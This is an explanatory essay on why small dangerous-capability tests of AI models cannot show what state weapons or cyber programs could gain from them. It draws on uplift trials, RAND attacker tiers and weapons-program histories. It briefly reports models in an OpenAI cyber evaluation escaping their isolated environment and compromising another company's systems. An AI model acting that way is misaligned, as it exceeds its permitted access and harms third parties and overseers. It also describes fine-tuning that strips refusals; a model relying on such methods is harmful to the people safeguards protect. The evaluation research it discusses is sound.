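# Why AI evaluators cannot reproduce the resources of state weapons and cyber programs

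## The claim and the terms it depends on

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone cause grave harm, usually by building a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon or by attacking computer networks. Most of the models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of them now also write software and carry out long tasks without supervision. The evaluator may be the company that developed the model, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or an outside firm.

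AI companies use evaluation results when deciding whether to release a model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that also tests models, compares the safety policies of twelve AI companies. Nine of the policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company promises to strengthen its safeguards or hold the model back. Many of the thresholds concern novices and small groups, but some concern far stronger users. Version 2.2 of the policy of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

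A state program is a government's organised, funded effort to develop weapons or conduct cyber operations. It may have thousands of specialists and years to work. A test team is the small group of people who use or attack an AI model in one evaluation, and it has hours or weeks. How much can the team's results establish about the program?

### Three forms of test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) sorts these evaluations into automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials.

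In an automated assessment, the evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks and scores the answers with little human labour. LAB-Bench, a harmless example, has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on reading the biology literature, interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. Anyone can rerun it on the next model. It measures what the model knows but not what a person could do with that knowledge, because no user takes part in the test.

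In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model, often playing an adversary, to draw out risky abilities and find weaknesses. In a harmless version, biologists judge how well the model plans a new experiment, or whether it can tell a promising research idea from a poor one. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that these exercises tend to stop once the model produces harmful text, and rarely check what the same specialists could have done with a search engine.

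An uplift trial makes that comparison by having some participants work with the model while a control group works without it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a small, harmless trial in which five researchers tried to reproduce the computations behind 20 published papers, with AI agents in some sessions and by hand in others. The agents sped up the work and helped the researchers get past obstacles. The five researchers were also co-authors and knew when they had help, which may have influenced the result.

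### Uplift, baseline and elicitation

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with the model than without it. What the actor could achieve without it is the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people alone),

so that a value of 1 means no help and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well. If people alone score zero, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has made a new actor capable. Whether a ratio is the right measure for a state, whose baseline is already high, is a separate matter.

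Organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute uses it in relation to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. Two reports of "no uplift" may therefore describe different things.

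Baselines differ between evaluations, and none of those below is the baseline of a national weapons laboratory. A trial estimates its baseline from its control group. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 practitioners of uplift studies, reports that some control groups were allowed only basic internet search, while others had access to human experts. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021.

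Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. A model that answers a bare question badly may do well once the evaluator rewrites the prompt, connects the model to software tools, allows it many attempts, or fine-tunes it (trains it further on chosen data). Refusals can also hide an ability, so some developers test a helpful-only version, one trained not to refuse. The elicitation gap is the ability that a better-resourced user could draw out but the test did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, cites cases in which outsiders reportedly gave a model better supporting software and revealed greater cyber ability than its pre-release tests had found. OpenAI's policy treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) extends the point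 to every provider, since each measures only the ability that its own prompts, software and fine-tuning budget brought out.

### What a bounded test looks like

A bounded test is an evaluation with fixed limits on people, time, money, data and tools. In practice every evaluation is bounded, and the limits can be tight even when the study is large.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran one of the largest such studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science and asked them to plan a fictional attack. One group planned with an unreleased model and another with only a search engine. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model's help on the second. Each participant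 played a fictional attacker with a budget of $7,500, or $75,000 in the nuclear scenario, which was about smuggling nuclear material and involved no weapon design. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

A difference counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring range, for new and revised plans alike. By that rule, the model gave material uplift only in the radiological scenario. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds on a retest.

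This is good evidence about amateurs with small budgets but hardly evidence about states, and Gupta and colleagues do not present it as such. They deliberately excluded experts from the participant pool, and nobody carried out any plan. *FUSE* (2026), an automated test suite, has a similar scope, with a non-expert adversary and no long-running autonomous tasks.

### Why one model gives different help to different users

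*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer by Carter Musheno for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a harmful outcome as lying behind a gate that an actor needs a ladder to reach. The rungs are expertise, money, materials, staff, equipment and legal authority. Each actor already has some of the rungs, and a model can add only certain others. It may explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply centrifuges or fissile material, so a novice with the explanation is still far from the gate. A state with centrifuges already knew the explanation, but it may benefit from help with simulation or procurement that would be of no use to the novice.

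Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe the cases in between. Lone actors gain mostly information and troubleshooting advice, but still lack tacit knowledge, the skill that people learn from practice and colleagues and that is hard to write down. People with university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask sharper questions and can spot a bad answer. Experts from a neighbouring field can use the model to work in one they do not know, while specialists in the field itself gain mainly speed and breadth. An organised group can turn information into working capacity by pooling its members' skills and equipment.

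The resources around a user matter as much as the user's skill. Chan and colleagues report a trial in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet alone. They also report a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which model access did not significantly improve task completion. Advice that is enough for computer-based work may not be enough in a laboratory. At the opposite end of the range, Musheno describes researchers who used AI models of DNA to design thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 that worked. This required expert staff, specially fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and long laboratory screening. Without the staff and laboratory work, a user of the same models would have had candidate sequences but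 no way to learn which ones worked.

Uplift also depends on the user's practice with the tool. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a person who had never used generative AI to gain little uplift at first, but possibly a good deal six months later.

### The argument in four premises

The case against reading state-level safety from a small test runs as follows.

1. What a model enables depends on who uses it and with what.
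2. State programs have resources that test teams lack.
3. Those resources change how much the model helps.
4. Results obtained with few resources do not fix the results with many.

It follows that a test which finds no uplift for a state does not show that there is none.

The argument requires that the "change" in the third premise be an increase in at least some cases, with extra resources making a model more useful, as the laboratory did for the bacteriophage designs. If extra resources only ever made a model less useful, because a well-staffed program has no need of it, a small test would overstate the help to a state, and a finding of no uplift would be reassuring.

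The resources are of two kinds, which put the evaluator in different positions. Some are differences in amount, such as more people, attempts, computing power or money. Zhang asks, for instance, whether an evaluator should count a success within five tries or within a hundred, given how many the imagined attacker could make. An evaluator can at least run the test with several different amounts and observe the trend, though how far that trend supports a forecast is a statistical question.

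Other differences are in kind. A state may hold secret data from earlier weapons work, which a test team without access cannot replace by writing more prompts. A state running a weapons program can also authorise its staff to do work that would expose a private researcher to prosecution. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that a study of AI assistance with weapons might inadvertently breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons, so researchers often substitute harmless tasks such as making a medicine or culturing low-risk bacteria. In cyber operations, a state can work against live networks, whereas evaluators mostly rely on simulations and test software. The same report warns that results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to settings where attackers cannot read it.

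Differences in amount are not always easy to separate from differences in kind. Ten more days gives a team more time, but a laboratory with ten years of experience has tacit knowledge that no team can acquire in ten days.

### Two claims that the argument does not make

Bounded tests are still useful. When a small team finds a dangerous ability, the ability exists, and a competent state with the same model could presumably draw out at least as much. Sometimes evaluators discover such an ability without looking for it. In July 2026, as Musheno recounts, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The episode revealed a great deal about what the models could do, without requiring a state's resources. The ability may not be uplift for a given state, however, since the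 state may have had it already. Tests with novices also answer questions about novices, which are important in their own right. As the machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, in testimony that Zhang quotes, existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

If a test can't rule out the possibility that models help state programs, that doesn't show that they do. Answering that question requires evidence about the states themselves.

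### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone disputes that a model's effect depends on its user, and most people agree that states have resources that test teams lack. The practitioners in the study by Paskov and colleagues said that evaluators cannot recruit highly capable threat actors, the people or states whose misuse a test is meant to represent, and must use students, professionals or subject experts instead. Musheno adds that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or military systems. Some evaluators work for governments and can use secret material, and AI agents can now do part of the work of a larger staff, so the open question is how much of this gap evaluators can close.

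The effect of those resources on uplift is much more contested. Chan and colleagues think states may gain less than others relative to their existing capabilities, though even a modest gain for a state could have larger consequences. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make experts more efficient or mainly enable novices. On nuclear weapons, Musheno cites a 2025 paper by David Allison and Stephen Herzog, who argue that AI may lower technical barriers for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. Their argument concerns what could happen and is not supported by a trial.

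Developers' own policies are in tension with the premise that results at small scale do not determine results at large scale. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for tests with enough resources "to extrapolate to realistic attackers", and Microsoft's has similar wording. If extrapolation works, evaluators could learn something about a state's capabilities from a modest test and a sound rule for scaling up its results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside rating, gave Microsoft's approach 75 percent on this point and called for more detail on the attackers' assumed resources. Without that detail, evaluators have no definite target for extrapolation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is stricter, treating a single study as informative about its own population, task and setting and requiring further evidence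 to generalize beyond them. Similarly, one of the practitioners interviewed said that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. Extrapolation seems most defensible where the state has more of what the test team had, but it is hard to see how it would work for secret data the team never had.

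## How state programs and test teams compare in staff, money and years

Staff, money and time are the easiest of a state's advantages to count. A test team has some of each, but a state has thousands of times more. Past weapons programs have varied widely in how much they achieved with these resources.

### RAND's five tiers of attacker

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sorts attackers into five tiers of "operational capacity". It concerns the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but its definitions would fit most cyber operations. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five tiers, and Google DeepMind's safety policy refers to the third. Each tier describes a single operation, and a large state can run many at once. The last column of the table converts RAND's figures into labour, counting a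 working year as 2,000 hours and "several" as four.

| Tier | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget, up to | Labour in person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 32 |
| 2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 160 |
| 3 | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 6,700 |
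| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups on standard operations | 100 | One year | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 2 million per year |

Two people who work with a model for 16 hours, the length of one developer's exercise, put in 32 person-hours, the same labour as an amateur-tier operation. One year of a top-tier operation takes 62,500 times as much labour, and such an operation lasts for years. A fourth-tier operation takes 6,250 times as much labour as the two people put in, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can carry out operations of that size more than 100 times a year.

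These ratios don't directly measure ability. Staff numbers can overstate a state's advantage, because a thousand people do not think a thousand times as well as one, many of them do work that no language model would speed up, and the two people in the test may be better than most of the thousand. Budgets understate the advantage, because a state can reuse the tools and access it already has. RAND warns that one more attack therefore costs the state far less than the capability cost to develop. The top two tiers also include advantages that headcounts don't measure, such as legal cover and the power to intercept communications.

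Estimates are also least certain at the state end of the scale. RAND's experts largely agreed about what attackers in the lower three tiers could do, but they agreed much less about the top two.

### Six attributes instead of one scale

RAND's scale assumes that an attacker with more people also has more money, skill and time. Real groups are less tidy. A patient biologist may have no money, and a rich criminal group may know nothing about its target. Zhang therefore rates a threat actor on six separate attributes:

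- **Technical sophistication** is skill with AI models, from typing prompts to altering a model's weights and inventing new methods.
- **Prior domain knowledge** is what the actor already knows about the harmful field without AI.
- **Organizational capacity** runs from a lone individual to an institution with 100 or more members and a memory that outlasts any of them.
- **Operational infrastructure** runs from publicly available resources to large permanent facilities.
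- **Financial capacity** runs from less than $1,000 to more than $10 million.
- **Time horizon** runs from less than a day to more than six months.

Zhang's work is a master's capstone at Tsinghua University, not an established standard, but it requires evaluators to state assumptions that the term "well-resourced" leaves open. One worked example is a radicalised graduate researcher with training, months of patience and a shared university laboratory, but little money and no helpers. Zhang suggests testing that profile with trained biologists and planning tasks. A test based on novices' factual questions would miss the help such a person needs.

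The taxonomy is less useful for states because its top brackets start too low. An organisation of 100 people falls in the same bracket as one of 1,000, and a budget of $11 million in the same bracket as one of $1 billion. The money brackets start low because Zhang based them largely on terrorist plots, including 40 in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. The capstone calls the highest money bracket preliminary.

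### The size of past programs

Histories of actual programs give a better sense of the upper end. A chapter by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) traces the growth of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000, not counting staff at the plants elsewhere in the country that produced the uranium and plutonium.

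The size of a biological program may be a poor guide to its results. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, looked for the reasons in how programs organised and managed their work. Her 2014 book of the same title gives figures for five programs.

| Program | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion (estimate) | Weapons using several long-known agents; work on engineered pathogens stayed exploratory |
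| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal using about half a dozen agents |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations only |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect | 6 years | About $10 million | No working biological weapon |

The Soviet program involved thousands of people and hundreds of facilities, and much of it ran through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. It cost about 50 times as much as the American program but probably did not achieve 50 times as much. Iraq's program had about 100 people, which would put it in Zhang's top bracket for organisation, but its bombs would have destroyed most of their own contents.

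Cyber programs are harder to measure. RAND collected national figures, including a US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020 and a remark by the FBI director that implied a Chinese workforce of more than 175,000 hackers. The Chinese figure comes from a rival government and doesn't show how many people work on any one target. Figures for single operations are even rarer. No government has published how many people worked on Stuxnet, the malware that attacked industrial controllers in Iran's uranium enrichment program, or what it cost.

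Duration is somewhat easier to measure. Zhang cites investigations by the security firm Mandiant in which the median intruder in 2025 spent 14 days inside a network before discovery, while about 6 percent stayed for more than a year. Those figures exclude the months of preparation before a break-in and any intruders who were never caught. RAND reports that most advanced state-backed intruders go undiscovered for years. Many national security experts also told its researchers that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A typical intrusion in the published data is therefore a poor model for a state's best operations.

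### How staff and time become skill

Los Alamos shows what the extra people and years were for, because most of the relevant physics was already written down. In April 1943 Robert Serber, a theoretical physicist, explained the essential idea of the bomb to the first recruits in five lectures. The laboratory then needed more than two years to build one.

The laboratory spent part of that time on a planned weapon that it gave up in July 1944. That spring, the staff had found that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples they had studied earlier. Oppenheimer considered resigning. The laboratory survived because it had a separate uranium design and enough people to pursue a harder route for plutonium. A group with only one team and one design might well have had to stop.

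As the staff grew, people could also specialise, sometimes in odd ways. Los Alamos hired an entomologist and other biologists because they were good at handling very small samples. A group of women, most of them scientists' wives, did the laboratory's calculations on mechanical calculators, with one adding, another multiplying and a third cubing. When the physicists struggled with a problem in fluid dynamics, Geoffrey Taylor, a British visitor who had spent his career on the subject, supplied much of the intuition they lacked.

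Experience of this kind builds tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi studied by interviewing nearly 50 current and former members of American nuclear weapons laboratories. A new designer, even one with the right physics background, needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee said the United States had only about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on the craft and given up. Although the designers had the world's fastest computers and software of up to a million lines, they still relied on judgment to decide which of the software's results to trust.

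A program with thousands of employees may depend on a few dozen of them, and a state without those people may get little from the rest of its staff.

The clearest example of written knowledge falling short is Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened in 1952. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article by Dennis in a CIA journal, recounts that Livermore's designers had everything Los Alamos had written down, and their first two tests still failed. However, they had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs and materials, and experienced designers might also have failed with those. Similarly, the Soviet Union had detailed documents about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to make its own, but it also had to build an entire nuclear industry in that time.

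Dennis concludes that a program without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but won't necessarily stop. MacKenzie and Spinardi call their evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive, and concede that civilian nuclear work can teach some of the same skills.

The problem seems worse in biology. Living organisms change in response to their surroundings and handling, so a procedure that works at one scale can fail at the next. In her book, Ouagrham-Gormley describes "communal knowledge", which a team holds jointly but no member holds in full, and finds that experience with one organism often doesn't transfer to another. The 2012 article adds that secrecy compounds the problem, because people who aren't allowed to talk to each other can't learn from each other. Several states wasted much of the time and staff they had.

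A short test includes almost none of this process. Its participants do not spend a month on an approach, see it fail and return with a better question. If a model helped a program mainly by working out why the last experiment had failed, a test without experiments would barely measure that help. It could also overrate a model whose plans seem sound but fail when carried out.

### The case against tacit knowledge

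In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey say they think safety assessments rely far too much on this barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive. They also review past efforts to document how to produce viruses, and argue that language models can put the important elements of such work into words. They questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and report that all three gave accurate guidance. In a June 2025 draft, they also object that existing benchmarks overlook the help a model gives to people who are already skilled.

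The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire difficult practical skills alone, but not how often this happens, since people who try and fail attract less attention. Making an explosive also differs from recovering a virus in that nothing has to be kept alive. The conversations with the models are evidence about the quality of their instructions, not about whether a beginner could carry them out. The laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues describe found no significant benefit, which is a reason to doubt that a beginner could. Recovering a virus is also an early step, and much of the trouble in the historical programs came later, when they tried to produce agents in quantity.

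Brent and McKelvey have a stronger case if they mean that the barrier is falling. Dennis gives the harmless example of the polymerase chain reaction, a standard method for copying DNA. When it was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but laboratories now buy a machine. Skills that one generation could pass on only by demonstration may be built into equipment or written down for the next, and a model that can answer questions at every step might speed this up.

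The dispute over whether written guidance can replace practice is decisive for novices, because instructions are nearly all that a model can give them. It matters less for states, but it affects how much we can learn about them from tests with novices. If written guidance is enough, a novice in a test can use a model almost as well as a government scientist can, and small tests are more informative about states than they seem. If practice is still essential, the same guidance is more useful to an organisation whose staff can try it, notice what went wrong and try again, so the novice is a poor stand-in. The laboratory trial and the weapons histories both suggest that practice is still essential, although the histories predate language models.

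### Aum Shinrikyo and North Korea

Two hard cases show what happens when a program has some of the resources it needs but not others. Aum Shinrikyo was a rich sect, and Zhang cites an estimate of $69 million in 2026 dollars for its production of sarin, the nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect also spent six years and about $10 million on biological weapons. That effort was at or near Zhang's top brackets for money and time, but it failed at every stage.

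Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same organisational obstacles in Aum as in much larger state programs. These obstacles can't fully explain why Aum failed to make a biological weapon, because the same leadership, working under the same secrecy, made a chemical one. Aum probably succeeded with chemicals partly because they behave more predictably than organisms, and partly because the sarin program appears to have received several times as much money as the biological one.

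A group like Aum arguably lacked a patient technical adviser, so a capable model could provide large uplift to an organisation with money but little skill. But a good adviser does not fix bad management, so the uplift could also be small. The history is consistent with either outcome, and a trial with unfunded novices wouldn't settle which is more likely.

North Korea is poor but has nuclear weapons, and Dennis cites it as proof that a state with enough time and determination is hard to stop. National income was a bad guide to what it could build because the government could concentrate its resources. The same is true of its cyber operations. RAND cites an allegation that they take 10 to 20 percent of the military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million. If that is right, the military budget is only about $4 billion, but the cyber share would still pay for 40 to 80 operations at the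 full price of RAND's fourth tier.

North Korea also had things that Aum could not buy, most importantly decades to work and a territory where the police supported the program. The comparison is imperfect, because the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is usually the material, while the main obstacle to a biological one is usually expertise. Still, the two cases cast doubt on phrases such as "moderately resourced state programs", the wording of Anthropic's former threshold. North Korea has a low national income but has been very patient and given its program high priority, so an evaluator who wants to imitate such a state has to decide which of its resources to treat as moderate.

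### AI agents as staff

Headcount, the basis of the comparison so far, is becoming a weaker measure because AI agents can now do work that attackers once needed specialists to do. Test teams can use agents too.

The best-documented example is an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of checking that a message comes from its supposed sender). Its designers built it to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US government standard and had come through two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, using roughly $100,000 of model usage. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor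 of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, and nobody had put the scheme into use. Leiden University, where some of the designers work, acknowledged the weakness in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly managed the project. Several copies of the model read the literature, ran experiments and sent each other messages. One copy examined the crucial idea and wrongly dismissed it. A second worked out how to use it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. With only one human involved, the copies did much of what the extra staff did at Los Alamos, including dividing up the work and catching each other's mistakes.

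This effort doesn't fit neatly into RAND's table. It took 60 hours of one person's time, which falls between the first and second tiers, and $100,000, which falls between the second and third, yet it produced a result that expert reviewers had missed. This doesn't show that 60 hours of agents equal two years of specialists, because the reviewers had other candidates to examine and nobody has counted the hours they spent on this one. Still, anyone who judged the effort by its headcount would have badly underestimated it.

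The HAWK case, in which the agents supplied most of the specialist knowledge themselves, is also awkward for the view that new tools always demand new experts. George Mason University (2024) summarised a podcast in which Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even AI does not remove the barrier to biological weapons, because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve. She was discussing weapons, not mathematics, and spoke before agents could work for days.

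A second result from Anthropic shows how much can depend on persistence. Another researcher asked the model to improve the best attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The first runs ended with claims that there was nothing easy to find. The researcher told the model to keep looking for something new, repeated the message in several forms, and within about a week had an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure caused by too little time and prompting, both of which a state can easily provide.

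Agents narrow the gap in staff but partly replace it with a gap in money. At $100,000 a project, RAND's fourth-tier budget would buy 100 efforts the size of the HAWK attack, and the top-tier budget would buy 10,000. A small evaluator can't match that, but a leading AI developer perhaps could, since it owns the model and has a lot of computing power. It may be able to run more agents than a poor state can. In purely computational work, the developer's disadvantage in labour could become very small, provided it spends the money on its tests.

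The HAWK result applies much less well to physical weapons. The scheme's full specification was public, failed ideas used only computing time, and running the complete attack on a computer proved that it worked. Checking is slower without such a demonstration, even in mathematics. The AES attack required too much computation to run, and two researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that an idea the model had found in a week was correct.

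Weapons programs usually have to check their work by experiment. American nuclear designers needed explosive tests because their software still left out "major pieces of physics", as one of them told MacKenzie and Spinardi, and they considered a prediction within 25 percent of the measured yield pretty good. Biological programs had to test whether an organism survived each increase in scale. AI agents could help weapons programs read the literature, plan experiments and interpret failures, and they might put into words some of what staff know only from practice. But they would not make a culture grow faster or provide a place to test a device. A thousand more agents could give a physical weapons program far more proposals than its laboratories could try.

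## Proprietary data and custom fine-tuning

Besides adding staff and agents, a state that holds a model's weights can change the model itself by training it further on data it chooses. If that data is secret, outside evaluators cannot try the same training in advance.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) The weights determine those probabilities, and developers first set them by training on an enormous amount of general text. Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and continues with a much smaller set of chosen examples. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the trainer repeats three steps many times:

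1. The trainer shows the model an example, such as a question with a good answer.
2. The training software calculates the loss, L = −log p(answer | question), where p is the probability that the model gave to that answer. The loss is zero if the model was certain of the answer, and it rises as the answer becomes less expected.
3. The software works out which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves it a very small distance in that direction.

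Reinforcement learning uses a score instead of a good answer. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the software adjusts the weights so that attempts like the better ones become more likely. This suits tasks where nobody can write out the ideal answer but anyone can check whether an attempt succeeded, such as writing a program that either runs or crashes.

Anyone fine-tuning a model needs its weights, suitable data, computing power and a way to score results. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them the weights, but those companies can then see the customers' data, which a secret program would be unlikely to want.

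Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing, elicit abilities it already had but used unreliably, and add knowledge that its original training lacked. An evaluator with the model's weights and a good training team can remove refusals and elicit hidden abilities as well as most states could, but it can't add knowledge from documents it doesn't have.

A state might not need to train the model. It could put secret documents in the model's prompt, or let the model search an archive of them. To do that without sending the secrets to a company's servers, it would still need its own copy of the weights.

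### Data that only governments hold

A state with an old weapons program may have weapons test records and design codes, the software that simulates how a weapon behaves. Its cyber and intelligence services may hold intercepted material and a stock of software flaws unknown to the software's makers. Each kind of data would serve a different purpose in training.

Test records pair a design with a measured result, so they could serve as training examples. They include failures, which scientists seldom publish. There are few of them, because weapons tests are slow and expensive. A design code could grade a model's proposals during reinforcement learning, and only computing time would limit how many it could score. But the model would learn the code's errors and gaps along with its physics.

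Training a model on secret software flaws would give it worked examples of how to find flaws that other experts had missed. Intercepted material would teach it more about one particular target than about hacking in general.

Governments have little reason to publish the results of training models on such material, so the public evidence comes from substitutes. OpenAI trained a model on the best specialist data it could assemble, and several groups of biologists have studied models that initially lacked certain data and later received it.

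### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a language model whose weights anyone can download. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to produce the most dangerous version they could, as described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. Like many governments, this adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a great deal of further training on a finished one.

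The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This reduced refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its other abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and in-house datasets. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they made extra training material for that skill.

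Many of the biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. But it beat o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, on only one of four in-house benchmarks, and by one point. It still fell short of the experts at finding protocol errors. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

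The training achieved little in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which contestants break into deliberately flawed software to find hidden text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, every model they tried, including o3, scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses that training on more security challenges did not fix, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches too early.

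Repeated attempts were more promising. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that the model would solve 75 percent of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. They note that a well-resourced actor could make that many attempts when privately searching public code for flaws, but needing so many would probably deter an intruder who wants to stay hidden in a live network.

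OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The study therefore simulated a well-funded, skilled trainer but judged the resulting model by how much it would help a novice. The benchmarks were not designed to measure whether the same model would be useful to a government laboratory.

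The data also fell far short of what a state would have. Wallace and colleagues describe it as fairly small and incomplete, with plenty of cryptography puzzles but no real examples of unknown software flaws. They did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training text. However, they had some of the best training software in the world, which few states could match. Their result is a fair estimate of what money and skill could do with that model and mostly ordinary data, but it does not set an upper limit for states.

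The estimate is also for a 2025 model. The general weaknesses that held gpt-oss back have shrunk in newer models. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete alone had been doubling every few months. Once a model can manage its time and tools, specialist data may help it more than it helped gpt-oss.

### Giving a model the data it lacked

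A study of protein models comes closer to the position of a state, which has data the developer did not have. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of words, by filling in hidden pieces. Some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how long that safeguard lasts once someone has the weights. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

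They trained their own versions of ESM-2, a widely used model, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. The models trained without viral proteins were worse at predicting the effects of mutations in those proteins but almost unchanged on other proteins, and the gap grew with model size. For the largest model, leaving out viral proteins lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

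Fine-tuning the filtered models on the missing sequences then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took less than $80 of computing time. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training computation, that is under half a percent of what the original training used.

With computing that cheap, the main barrier is access to the data. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding and preparing the data, which is reasonable for viral proteins because most of the sequences are public. If the data had been secret, an outsider could not have done the experiment at any price, while the data's owner would only have had to prepare it.

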